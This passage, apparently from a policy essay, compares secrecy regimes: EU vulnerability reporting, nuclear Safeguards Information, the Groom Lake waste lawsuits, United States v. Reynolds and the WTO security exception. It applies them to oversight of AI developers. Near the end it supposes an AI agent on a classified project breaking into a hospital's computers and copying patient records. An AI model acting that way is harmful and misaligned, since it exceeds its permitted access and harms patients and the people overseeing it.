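The main security objection to these rules is that a government office collecting reports of unpatched flaws becomes worth attacking. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) describes the EU platform as a constantly updated registry of dangerous unfixed weaknesses and calls it "an extraordinary target". More than 50 security specialists raised the same concern about the draft Act in an open letter of October 2023. They also feared that governments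 would use the reports for spying, and asked for an explicit ban on doing so. The final Act doesn't seem to contain one.

Even an agency with expertise in cybersecurity can lose control of what companies send it. In January 2024, intruders used flaws in remote-access software to enter a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments and plans. CISA found no evidence that they had copied the files, but about five months later it warned the plants that the files might have been accessed.

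A notice is more likely to leak when more teams have it. Suppose each national team has a 1% chance of leaking a particular notice before the fix is ready. If all 27 teams have it and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 24%. The real probabilities are unknown, and some teams are surely more secure than others, but the calculation shows why a team might wait a few days before circulating a notice about an easily exploited flaw.

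Under the Commission's regulation, a team may withhold notices from another country's team if that team has been hacked or can't keep them confidential. The regulation lists serious resource constraints and outdated software as warning signs. If attackers compromise the platform, teams may stop circulating notices through it until ENISA confirms that it is secure again. The Act also requires strict security and need-to-know access for information about flaws that have no remedy.

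The best reply to critics is that the platform should hold less dangerous information than they suggest. It receives compulsory reports only about flaws that attackers already use, and the full description isn't due until after a fix appears. Withholding the reports wouldn't protect anyone from those attackers, and the authorities responsible for hospitals and power companies might not learn of the flaw.

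This reply is convincing for most flaws, but a flaw is much less dangerous when one attacker knows about it than when everybody does. If a notice were stolen, a flaw used in a single intrusion could be used in thousands. Even a general description may be enough for a skilled attacker. The argument for collecting early warnings is therefore much stronger than the argument for collecting full technical details before a fix is ready.

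An office that receives AI incident reports could follow the same principle. It needs to know quickly which model was involved, what it did and who is in danger, but it doesn't always need a copy of the exploit or the instructions that defeated the safeguards. Inspectors could read those on the developer's premises if the law required the developer to preserve them and let the inspectors in.

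## Nuclear plants and a secret air base: regulators cleared to see secrets

Inspectors at American nuclear plants routinely read security plans that the public may not see. In the 1990s, federal and state environmental inspectors had similar access to a secret air base in Nevada. Both regimes restrict publication but let the regulator read the whole file. The state AI acts do not allow this for redacted documents. But a regulator's access may not help injured people who need the same facts, as workers at the air base discovered.

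### What Safeguards Information covers

Safeguards Information is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's label for details of how companies guard nuclear sites and materials. It is unclassified, so reading it doesn't require a federal security clearance. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the commission restrict it no more than necessary, if a leak could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage. The rules apply to sites including power reactors, certain research reactors and stores of spent fuel, according to the Federal Register (2005).

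The commission's regulation, in the eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, lists what companies must protect, including:

- the site's overall security plan, alarm layouts and guards' patrol routes
- the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack
- lists showing which safety equipment is vital to protect
- parts of inspection reports that reveal uncorrected weaknesses in the security system

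This list is much more precise than the redaction clauses in the state AI acts, which refer only to "public safety" or "national security". A plant operator would struggle to fit an embarrassing maintenance record into the list unless the record would help a thief or saboteur.

The label has no standard expiry date, but it must come off once the information no longer meets the criteria. For example, the schedule for a series of nuclear shipments loses its protection ten days after the last shipment. When a plant fixes a security weakness, officials consider whether disclosing it could still harm plants with similar systems. AI regulators would need a similar test because a technique that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's.

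### Who may read it

A reader normally needs an FBI criminal-records check, a background check showing that they are trustworthy, and a need to know the particular information. According to a later rule on govinfo, before 2005 the commission could require fingerprinting only for access through power-reactor licensees and applicants. A separate regulation exempts people in certain jobs from these checks, including members of Congress, police officers, and state governors and the employees they designate. A state can therefore have an official read a plant's security plan without going through the federal clearance process.

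The commission's resident inspectors work at the plants. Under section 50.70 of its regulations, operators must give them office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, subject to ordinary security and safety checks. An operator can't restrict them to a redacted version of its security plan.

The handling rules are strict but not especially expensive to follow. A small AI office could meet many of them with a good safe and a dedicated laptop. Each document must show who decided that it contains Safeguards Information and when. Staff must lock papers in a security container when leaving them unattended, and anyone posting papers must use two sealed envelopes, with nothing on the outer one to show what is inside. Staff may work on the information only on approved systems, such as a computer that is not connected to any network that unauthorised people use.

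### Outsiders in a licensing hearing

People whom a nuclear licence could affect may ask to challenge it at a hearing, usually before a licensing board of the commission's own judges. They must submit contentions, which are specific objections that the board can decide. Someone who needs Safeguards Information to write or argue a contention has to go through several steps:

1. They ask the organisation that produced the document, often the plant's operator, to decide whether they have a need to know. If the commission's staff also hold the document, the staff decide instead.
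2. They undergo the FBI and background checks, unless they are exempt.
3. If there is a dispute about their need to know, the hearing's presiding officer settles it.
4. The presiding officer can order disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it.

Under the regulation published by FindLaw, an order in a hearing on a nuclear-waste repository can limit disclosure to participants and their qualified witnesses and lawyers, who may have to sign nondisclosure affidavits. An expert can then tell the judges about a weakness in a security plan without revealing it to the press.

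Outsiders may have little time to request sensitive documents. When TRISO-X applied to make fuel for advanced reactors, a notice published on 3 February gave potential parties until 13 February to request such documents and until 4 April to request a hearing (Federal Register, 2023). The early deadline leaves time for background checks, but a local group that heard about the application two weeks after the notice would probably have missed its chance to see the documents, though it could still request a hearing.

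In a 2004 case, the NRC refused to give an environmental group, the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, access to Safeguards Information. Duke Energy wanted to test four fuel assemblies containing a mixture of uranium and plutonium at its Catawba plant in South Carolina. Plutonium can be used in nuclear weapons, so the group had good reason to ask about security. A licensing board granted it access, but the commissioners reversed the decision because the group hadn't shown that the information was indispensable for framing its formal objections.

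This test is hard for outsiders to meet, because they may need to read a document before they can explain why they need it. But the commissioners were reasonably concerned that if filing a petition were enough to obtain a plant's security plans, many more people would hold them, and any of them could leak the plans. Background checks reduce that risk but can't stop a trustworthy person from losing a file.

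Under the current definition of "need to know", the information must be necessary for a specific contention and the reader must have the skill to use it. This favours a well-funded group with a nuclear engineer over a group of worried neighbours. It would be fairer for a licensing judge to read the disputed document first and release the passages relevant to the contention. In the Catawba case, the group wanted to check the work of the regulator, whose own access was never in dispute.

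### The lawsuits over Groom Lake

Groom Lake is a dry lake bed in Nevada beside a secret air base known as Area 51. In 1994 former workers and a worker's widow, Helen Frost, brought two lawsuits. They claimed that open burning of hazardous waste at the base had poisoned workers, according to *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1998).

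Both suits relied on the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a 1976 statute that governs hazardous waste from its creation to its disposal. The act requires federal agencies to list the places where they store or dispose of hazardous waste, and it requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to annually inspect federal facilities that handle such waste. The lists and the inspection results must be public, except for trade secrets and similar confidential business information.

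In her suit, Frost accused the Air Force of breaking the act's rules on inventories, storage and disposal, and asked the court to stop the burning and impose civil penalties. The plaintiffs in the other suit, *Kasza v. Browner*, accused the EPA of failing to inspect the base and to publish the results.

After the workers sued the EPA, its staff inspected the base from 6 December 1994 to 10 March 1995, according to *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Air Force completed its waste inventory and signed an agreement with the EPA on future compliance. The district court found that the workers had obtained the inspection and inventory by suing.

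Nevada had access even earlier. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall told the court that cleared state environmental officials had been able to enter the base since 1990 to monitor and enforce environmental law. The EPA also gave cleared Nevada officials its final inspection report. State regulators can therefore work inside one of the country's most secret facilities if the federal agency that controls it lets them in.

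But the EPA refused to publish the inspection report and the inventory because they were classified. In 1995 the district judge, Philip Pro, ruled that the waste statute had no exception for classified information. The EPA had to publish them unless the president exempted the base, and the judge gave the agency time to request an exemption.

### What the president's exemption removed

The president may exempt a federal facility from any of the statute's requirements if he finds that doing so is in the "paramount interest" of the United States. On 29 September 1995, President Clinton used that power to exempt the base from any waste rule requiring "the disclosure of classified information" about it "to any unauthorized person" (*Presidential Determination on Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location*, Federal Register, 1995).

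The exemption left every other legal requirement at the base in force:

| Requirement | After the exemption |
|---|---|
| Store and dispose of hazardous waste lawfully | Still applies |
| Send the EPA an inventory of waste sites | Still applies |
| Let the EPA inspect the base every year | Still applies |
| Share information with Nevada | Still applies, but only authorised officials may receive classified parts |
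| Publish the inventory and inspection results | Applies only to unclassified information |

The limits on Clinton's exemption were an achievement, because he could have gone much further. In 1980 President Carter had completely exempted Fort Allen, a military site in Puerto Rico, from the waste statute and other environmental laws. Clinton's exemption kept the facts from the public but still let the regulator see them. Under the EU's national security exclusion, an AI regulator has no obligations to enforce and receives no records to review.

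The workers objected that the exemption covered whatever officials might classify later, so those officials could widen it without asking the president again. The Ninth Circuit found the exemption valid because the president himself had decided that the base shouldn't have to disclose classified information. The workers still had a point, since Widnall told the court that the Air Force could classify a combination of harmless facts if together they revealed something secret. If officials apply this reasoning, known as the mosaic theory, broadly enough, very little may be left to publish.

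The EPA argued that it never needed an exemption, because federal law makes it a crime to give defence secrets to people not entitled to them. The Ninth Circuit declined to decide this because Clinton had already granted one. If Congress requires a federal agency to publish AI test results, it should specify what happens to classified results, so that officials don't have one duty to publish them and another to keep them secret.

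### Nine determinations, then silence

An exemption under the waste statute lasts at most one year, but the president may grant another by making a new finding. Each January the president must tell Congress which exemptions he granted the previous year and why.

Presidents Clinton and Bush issued one determination for Groom Lake each year from 1995 to 2003. The last that appears to be public is the Federal Register's *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada* (2003), which Bush signed on 16 September of that year. He reported it to Congress on 28 January 2004 in his *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (2004).

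It is unclear whether the exemption is still renewed. FAS's *Bush Administration Documents on Secrecy Policy*, which runs to January 2009, lists no later determination, but it also omits the known 2002 renewal. *Presidents and DoD Hide Behind Secrecy Shield at Area 51*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, mentions exemptions "most recently in 2003 and 2004". The second date may refer to the January 2004 message. Without a renewal, the exemption would have expired by September 2004. Even then, the base's reports wouldn't automatically have become public, because the government could still have argued that the criminal ban on disclosing secrets prevented publication.

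Yearly renewal did little to force reconsideration, since the published texts barely changed. But a president had to sign each renewal, so Congress and the public knew that the secrecy continued. Nobody has to renew a redaction under the state AI acts, so it leaves no comparable record. A yearly renewal for AI redactions would be more useful if the developer also had to explain what had changed and why the earlier reasons still applied.

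Presidents have recently used a similar power under the Clean Water Act to lift pollution rules themselves. In April 2026 President Trump exempted Air Force jet training over the Owyhee desert. An environmental group was already suing over metal fragments and flares falling into rivers there. In KLCC's *President Trump OKs supersonic jets over Owyhee desert* (2026), a law professor said the exemption made the group's lawsuit "almost impossible to win". The exemption lasts until 20 April 2027, according to Akin Gump's *Presidential Determination Concerning The Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations*.

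On 10 November 2026 Trump exempted federal firefighting, including drops of fire retardant from aircraft, from most federal, state and local water-pollution requirements for a year. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Concerning Wildfire Suppression Activities in the United States* (2026) again mentions a pending lawsuit. The exemption leaves two sections of the Clean Water Act in force but lifts much more than a duty to publish, and it shows that "paramount interest" can extend well beyond military secrets. A legislature that wants an exemption like Clinton's should authorise the withholding of specified information and forbid the president to suspend the underlying safety duties.

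### How the workers lost the means to prove their case

Frost's suit against the Air Force failed for a different reason, the state secrets privilege. This rule of evidence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1953, lets the government keep military secrets out of a lawsuit. In February 1995 Widnall claimed the privilege over ten categories of information about the base, including "security sensitive environmental data".

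She gave a plausible reason for including waste. Foreign intelligence services collect samples of air, water and soil because the chemicals in them can reveal what a military site is working on. The absence of a chemical may also rule out a particular weapon or material. A complete inventory of the base's waste could therefore have helped an adversary work out what the Air Force was building.

To win, Frost had to prove that there was or had been hazardous waste at the base. The Air Force would neither confirm nor deny this in court, and the privilege blocked nearly all the documents she requested. The district judge privately read classified statements from Widnall and an Air Force general, upheld the privilege and ruled for the Air Force.

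The Ninth Circuit agreed in January 1998. The judges read the secret statements and found a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. They held that the subject of the suit was itself a state secret and that no protective procedure would allow the case to proceed. Frost couldn't see the evidence on any terms, whereas a nuclear licensing board can sometimes give an outsider access under a protective order. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in November 1998. By then Wally Kasza, a sheet-metal worker at the base who had helped start the litigation, had died.

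One of the three appeal judges, A. Wallace Tashima, accepted the result but objected to part of the reasoning. He thought that Congress had already decided who could keep waste information secret when it gave that power to the president. The majority's view let a department head withhold the same information with far less accountability:

| | Presidential exemption | State secrets privilege |
|---|---|---|
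| Who invokes it | The president | The head of the department that controls the information |
| What it does | Suspends a legal requirement | Keeps evidence out of a lawsuit |
| How long it lasts | Up to one year, then needs renewal | No fixed end |
| Who must learn of it | Congress, each January | The court hearing the case |

The majority answered that the exemption and the privilege serve different purposes, since the exemption concerns regulation and the privilege concerns evidence in court. Tashima's reply is stronger, because both exist to protect secrets, and Congress would gain little from demanding a yearly presidential decision if an official could avoid it by invoking the privilege. His view would have affected only one of Widnall's ten categories, the environmental data. That data would have needed the president's approval, which it had by 1995, so Frost would have lost anyway.

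The majority also suggested that a citizen could sue over whether an exemption was in the country's paramount interest. Tashima doubted that judges could overrule a president on that question. Even if they could, the government might again use the privilege to withhold the evidence needed to decide it.

### What the inspection could not do for the workers

By March 1995 EPA inspectors knew what waste was at the base. Cleared Nevada officials later received the inspectors' report, and judges read it in private. The workers, who had the strongest personal reason to read it, were still not allowed to. No outsider could check whether the inspectors had done their job well.

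The EPA's unclassified statements gave the workers little help. Two of its officials told the court that the Air Force was providing adequate information about the base, which doesn't show whether anyone had burned waste illegally. The workers also asked for inspections covering earlier years, when many of the alleged exposures would have happened, but the court refused because the EPA was now complying with its duties.

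The Justice Department's environmental crimes section investigated possible crimes at the base and sought interviews with current and former workers. It later told the court only that it had finished and closed its file. Meanwhile, the same lawyers in another part of the department were defending both the Air Force and the EPA. The workers called this a conflict of interest, since the EPA was supposed to police the Air Force. The court rejected the argument because the workers had never been the lawyers' clients and hadn't shown that the arrangement affected them, but sharing lawyers was still a poor arrangement for an inspector that needed to look independent.

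POGO argues that the government used secrecy to protect itself. It points to a May 2005 emergency manual for the F-117A stealth fighter that the government had released, describing the aircraft's materials and the hazardous by-products of burning wreckage. POGO says this information resembled what the workers had asked for and could have helped them find out what was making them ill.

The manual is good evidence that some of this information could eventually be public. It doesn't prove that Widnall's claim was false ten years earlier, or that workers had burned the same materials at Groom Lake. But a patient may still need a list of chemicals long after the list has lost its military value, and a court that dismisses a suit to protect state secrets doesn't set a date for reviewing the secrecy claim.

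The law could let workers get medical help without having to prove a violation. A cleared toxicologist could read the inventory and tell a worker's doctor which tests to run, without revealing the chemical's source or the aircraft it came from. Even the choice of tests might reveal too much if only one secret programme used a particular compound, but the toxicologist could often name a broad group of chemicals instead. The government could also pay for treatment without admitting what had happened, which would matter more to a sick worker than winning a declaration in court.

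### What a cleared regulator needs

An AI regulator would need staff it can trust with secret information, a secure place for them to read it and a legal right to enter developers' premises. The state AI acts provide none of these in full, since they create no inspectors and give no official a right to visit a developer.

The vetting a state's inspectors need depends on whose secrets they will read. To inspect classified federal work, they need federal clearances, as Nevada's inspectors had at Groom Lake. For a developer's own security flaws, the state could copy the rules for Safeguards Information by passing a statute that lists what needs protection, requires background checks and punishes leaks. States already use FBI checks for teachers, so they wouldn't have to invent the procedure. The inspectors would also have to understand AI systems well enough to read a training log.

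Leaving sensitive files at the developer's premises avoids creating a single target for attackers. But an inspector who can't remove anything will find it hard to compare developers, and the company may learn which documents worry the inspector. The office should therefore at least keep its own notes, in a locked room and on an isolated computer.

A law that lets a regulator enter a site should also require it to inspect. The EPA was required to inspect Groom Lake every year but didn't start until a lawsuit forced it to. An AI statute could require the regulator to publish the date of each inspection, the number of inspectors and whether the developer refused them anything. Those details would rarely help an attacker, and if none were published, the public would know that no inspection had taken place.

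Speed matters more for AI inspections than it did at the air base. The EPA's inspection took about three months. In that time, a developer could retrain a model several times or delete the logs of a failed test. Inspectors would need clearances in advance and the power, before they arrive, to order a developer to preserve the model and its records.

Finally, the regulator should be able to give injured people useful information without showing them the whole file. Suppose an AI agent on a classified military project breaks into a hospital's computers. A cleared inspector could tell the hospital which machines the agent entered, when it left and which patient records it may have copied. The hospital could then repair its systems and warn its patients without learning what the project was for.

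## Who checks a claim of national security: an accident report and a trade dispute

Judges in the Groom Lake case at least read the Air Force's classified explanations before accepting that the facts had to stay secret. Forty-five years earlier, in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar claim without reading the document the Air Force was withholding. That document is now public, so anyone can compare it with what officials told the Court. World trade law has a security exception that seems to give governments even more discretion, but the tribunals that apply it have been less trusting.

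### The crash and the widows' lawsuit

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The dead included three civilian engineers, whose widows sued the US government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that makes the government liable for negligence much as a private person would be.

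The widows asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of three surviving crew members. The Air Force first objected under its own regulations, which kept such reports inside the service. When that argument failed, Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter filed a formal claim of privilege, stating that the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified.

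The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the government to show him the documents privately. When it refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000 in total. The government could therefore keep the documents secret, but it bore the financial loss instead of the widows. An appeals court agreed with him. Fisher (2008), in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, told a Senate committee that the court had warned it was only a small step from the privilege the government wanted to a privilege for embarrassing records.

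### The test the Supreme Court set

In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the award by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson set out a test that American courts still use:

1. The head of the department that controls the information must claim the privilege formally, after considering the matter personally.
2. The judge must decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military secrets.
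3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim.
4. If the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege wins, however great the need.

Vinson compared the judge's problem to the one posed by a witness who refuses to answer because the answer might incriminate him. A judge who made the witness explain fully would force him to incriminate himself. Vinson concluded that if the circumstances alone show a reasonable danger, the judge should not insist on seeing the evidence, even alone in chambers. The comparison isn't very convincing, because the witness is trying to keep his secret from the state, whereas a judge who reads an Air Force report is a federal official with a duty to protect it.

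Vinson applied the test and found that the report might well mention secret electronics, since the plane had been testing them. The widows' need for the report seemed weak to him because they hadn't accepted the offer to question the survivors. The widows pointed out that in a criminal case the government must drop the charges if it won't release evidence the defendant needs. Vinson answered that this rule applies to the government as a prosecutor, and here it was a defendant that had consented to be sued only on certain terms.

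The widows later settled for $170,000, about 75% of the original award.

### What the report contained

The Air Force opened its old accident reports to the public in 1996. In February 2000 Judith Palya Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, found a website that sold copies. She paid $63 for 220 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*. She had hoped to learn about his secret work but found almost nothing about it.

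She found a great deal about negligence. Maintenance supervisors had not followed technical orders or installed heat shields to reduce the fire hazard in the B-29's engines. When the first engine failed, the crew mistakenly feathered the fourth, turning its propeller blades edge-on so that it stopped pulling. They could not get it working again before the crash, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

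The report mentioned secret equipment without describing it. It named the 3150th Electronics Squadron and said the squadron's projects needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher.

Fisher considers this proof that the executive branch misled the Court. He points out that newspapers had reported the secret equipment the day after the crash, and a judge could have blacked out the few details about the mission. The widows needed evidence of negligence, and the squadron's name was not relevant to that.

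In its 2006 brief in *Herring v. United States*, the Justice Department defended the government's claim by arguing that the flight was connected to Banshee, a project to develop a pilotless guided missile, and that releasing the accident report could have led to further disclosures about the project. The report also described mechanical faults in the B-29 and how the Air Force wanted them fixed. A district judge had accepted in 2004 that such details could have compromised national security in the wrong hands.

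The argument about mechanical faults is stronger than it first looks, because the Soviet Union had copied the B-29 from American planes that landed on its territory, and a list of engine repairs might have helped it maintain its own bombers. But in the same brief, the government argued that the widows could have gone to trial without the report, partly because it knew of no sign that earlier B-29 engine fires were classified. That partly weakens the argument for secrecy. If the fires were public knowledge, at least some of the report's account of the engines was probably safe to release.

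Finletter and Harmon may have wanted to hide the negligence, or they may have claimed secrecy for the whole file because the flight was secret, without asking which pages needed to be. The evidence doesn't establish their motive. Either way, Kirkpatrick could have read the report in an afternoon and told the widows at least that the Air Force had ignored its own maintenance orders.

### Why the case stayed closed

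The families asked the Supreme Court to correct its decision, and it refused in 2003. They then filed a new suit alleging fraud on the court and sought more than $1 million in current money, the difference between the award and the settlement.

In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the Third Circuit required the families to show an intentional fraud by an officer of the court that was directed at the court itself and in fact deceived it. Because the alleged fraud consisted of sworn statements, the families first had to show perjury. A statement isn't perjury if it has a reasonable, truthful interpretation.

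The outcome depended largely on the word "its". Finletter had objected to any disclosure of "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families took "its" to mean the secret equipment, about which the report revealed almost nothing. The judges thought the word more naturally meant the airplane, and the widows' lawyers had read it that way in their original brief to the Supreme Court. On that reading, Finletter's statement could be true, since the report discussed how the airplane worked.

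The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether the report contained military secrets. The judges added in a footnote that they would have owed the government some deference on that question, because it is nearly impossible to know which minor facts would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

Courts have good reason to protect old judgments. They have dismissed many cases because of state secrets, and none would ever be final if declassification were enough to reopen them. But the families never had a stage at which anybody would compare the claim with the document, because it was considered too secret to read in 1953 and reading it in 2005 could no longer change the outcome. A law that relies on later declassification to deter false claims therefore has only a weak deterrent.

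### The security exception in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers treaties that limit tariffs and other trade barriers. Its panels, usually of three people, judge disputes between members. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

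The words "which it considers" in Article XXI suggest that a state may decide for itself whether the exemption applies. No panel had interpreted them until Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on its freight, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025). From January 2016, Russia barred Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan from entering directly by road or rail. Russia argued that once it had invoked Article XXI, the panel could only record that fact.

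The panel disagreed. Its report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), gives three possible meanings of "which it considers". The phrase might let a member decide only whether its action is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or even whether one of the three listed circumstances exists.

The panel rejected the last and widest meaning. The list is meant to limit a member's discretion, and it could not do so if the member also decided whether it applied. Whether there is a war, and whether a government acted during it, are also facts that an outsider can establish. Governments also joined the agreement to make trade predictable, which would be impossible if each could cancel its obligations just by announcing an emergency.

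The panel held that an "emergency in international relations" generally means armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It does not include ordinary political and economic disputes.

The panel gave the member more discretion over the remaining questions, but required good faith. A member must explain its security interests well enough to show they are genuine, and its action must be at least plausible as a way to protect them. The member has to explain more when the emergency is less like war.

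| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel |
| Did the member act during it? | The panel |
| Which security interests are essential? | The member, in good faith |
| Was the action necessary? | The member, unless its explanation is implausible |

Russia won the case. Its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were plainly an emergency, and restricting traffic across their border was a plausible response. But a government can fail even the plausibility test. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but found no plausible connection between that emergency and the country's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster.

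Article XXI also has a separate clause that lets a member withhold any information "the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". This clause has no list of circumstances, so the panel's main argument doesn't apply to it. A tribunal could still require good faith, but it would have little else to examine. A legislature that copied this wording into an AI statute would come close to letting developers decide what to disclose.

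### The steel tariffs

In 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, arguing that the imports harmed domestic producers and so threatened national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained to the WTO. AIST's *WTO Rejects Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* reports that WTO panels ruled for all four on 9 December 2022 because the United States had not imposed the tariffs in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

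American negotiators proposed the original wording in the 1940s. According to the 2019 panel, they were thinking particularly of 1939 to 1941, when the United States took security measures before it entered the Second World War. A glut of cheap steel is very different from those circumstances.

The United States rejected the rulings the same day. The Office of the US Trade Representative said the country had held for over 70 years that WTO panels cannot review questions of national security (USTR, 2022). It also said that excess production in China and elsewhere threatened American industry and security, and that the duties would stay.

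The United States then announced an appeal, although it had already blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body. Farge and Blenkinsop (2022) explained in *WTO finds US metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified* that the appeal would therefore go into a "legal void". The appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, and the United States did not have to change anything.

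Alexander (2023) argues in *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling* that the rulings put an end to the idea that a member may invoke the exception whenever it suits its interests. This is right about the panels' reasoning but too optimistic about the rulings' effect. The European Court of Justice can bind a government that cites national security too freely, but these panels could not bind the United States, which was able to disable the appeal. The United States did not reject every panel, however. In August 2023 USTR (2023) was "pleased" with one that recognised the same tariffs as security measures and ruled against China's retaliation.

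### How much secrecy is unnecessary

Judges have more reason to inspect documents if officials often classify too much. The best-known estimates of how often this happens come from people who handled secrets. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee that about half of classification decisions went too far. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should never have been classified. The most recent government-wide totals, for 2017, can't be used to check these estimates because they count classification decisions without identifying the mistaken ones.

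Both figures are impressions. Neither Haave nor Kean drew a random sample, and Kean read his files after the attacks, when much of their content was already known.

Decisions on appeal are better evidence, because somebody has to examine each document. In its first two decades, the interagency panel that hears declassification appeals released at least some more text in roughly 70% of the documents it ruled on. But people appeal when they expect to win, and many of the documents were old enough for the need for secrecy to have passed. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that agencies keep documents secret too long than that they were wrong to classify them in the first place.

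Fisher gives two other examples. A Canadian inquiry examined the case of Maher Arar, whom the United States had sent to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. The Canadian government fought to keep parts of the findings secret, but a court allowed the release of most of the disputed passages. In 1971, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold told the Supreme Court that publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would gravely endanger the United States. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat" from their publication, and that officials who classify documents mainly fear embarrassment. His admission is more credible because he had argued the opposite in court, but it is still only one person's judgement about a single set of documents.

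Use of the state secrets privilege has also grown. The Los Angeles Times counted five invocations between 1953 and 1970, and 50 between 1970 and 1994. The increase could reflect abuse or more lawsuits about secret programmes.

A reliable estimate of how often agencies overclassify would require outside reviewers with security clearances to examine a random sample of recent documents without seeing the original markings. Inspectors general have checked samples since Congress told them to in 2010, but the samples were too small and too varied to give a rate for the whole government. Current evidence suggests that overclassification is common, but not that any particular national security claim is probably false.

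### Three ways to test secret evidence

The simplest method is private inspection, in which the judge reads the document alone. Congress has let federal judges do this in other areas, including public-records disputes since 1974 and criminal trials involving classified evidence since 1980. Britain abandoned its rule of near-total deference in 1968, when its highest court decided in *Conway v. Rimmer* that judges could read disputed documents and overrule a minister. The U.S. Supreme Court had relied on an earlier British case, *Duncan v. Cammell Laird*, in *Reynolds*.

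Private inspection by a judge takes little effort and reveals the secret to very few people, but the judge hears only the government's explanation of why a passage is dangerous, with nobody to explain why it matters to the case. A judge reading the B-29 report might not have realised how important the missing heat shields were.

A second method is to let a party's own lawyer read the evidence after getting a security clearance. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay do this at a secure office. The widows' lawyer would have spotted the heat shields, but he could not have told his clients what he had read, so they would have had to accept or refuse a settlement without knowing the reasons for his advice. The government also decides who gets a clearance, so a client may not be able to use the lawyer they want. American courts have been reluctant to force this arrangement on the government in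 state-secrets cases. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) a federal appeals court refused to let the plaintiffs' lawyers take part in its private examination of the government's claim.

Britain and Canada also use special advocates, cleared lawyers who argue for the excluded person but do not act as that person's own lawyer. A special advocate can challenge both the need for secrecy and the evidence itself. After reading the secret file, however, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the excluded person without permission. If the file places that person at a meeting in Paris on a certain day, the advocate can't ask where the person was, so an innocent explanation may never reach the judge.

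The European Court of Human Rights tried to limit this unfairness in *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009). It held that suspected terrorists detained by the government must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates effectively. This usually means giving them a summary, which helps most when the secret is a source or a method, and least when the allegation itself would identify the informant.

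A court that reviews a developer's redactions under a state AI act would have an easier task. The redacted text is normally not classified, so the judge needs no federal permission to read it, and American courts already handle trade secrets by inspecting them privately and showing them only to lawyers.

### Whether officials should have the last word

In *Reynolds*, Vinson left the final decision on the privilege to the judge, but it worked like a self-judging exemption because no judge compared the claim with the document. The redaction clauses in the state AI acts carry the same risk, because a redaction must be "necessary" but no official has a right to read the redacted text. The trade exception received real scrutiny in 2022 despite its wording, but the losing government ignored the result. Claims under an exemption therefore need to be checked by someone who can see the facts and whose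 decision has consequences.

The best argument for deference is that officials know about threats that judges do not. An intelligence agency knows what its adversaries have already learned, so it can tell when a harmless-looking detail would be useful to them. A judge who sees only one document may never learn what it would reveal in combination with others. Mistaken disclosure can also do more harm than mistaken secrecy. A plaintiff may lose money if a judge wrongly upholds secrecy, but a judge who wrongly orders disclosure may expose an agent or a weapon, and no appeal can undo that.

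This argument justifies deference on how dangerous a fact would be in an adversary's hands, but not on whether the document contains that fact. Kirkpatrick did not need to know about Soviet intelligence to see whether the accident report described the secret electronics. Similarly, the 2019 trade panel examined the emergency itself and largely left Russia to decide how to respond. William Webster, a former federal judge who had led both the FBI and the CIA, went further and told the Senate that judges are better placed than officials to balance the risk of disclosure against the interests of justice.

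An AI developer has a weaker claim to deference than the Air Force did. It may know its model better than anyone, but it doesn't know what foreign intelligence services are looking for, and it has money at stake. A legislature could also adopt Kirkpatrick's solution. If a developer refuses to show a regulator a redacted test result in confidence, the regulator could assume that the model failed the test. The developer could keep its secret, but it would gain nothing by hiding a bad result.

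## Research on people: emergency treatment and classified studies

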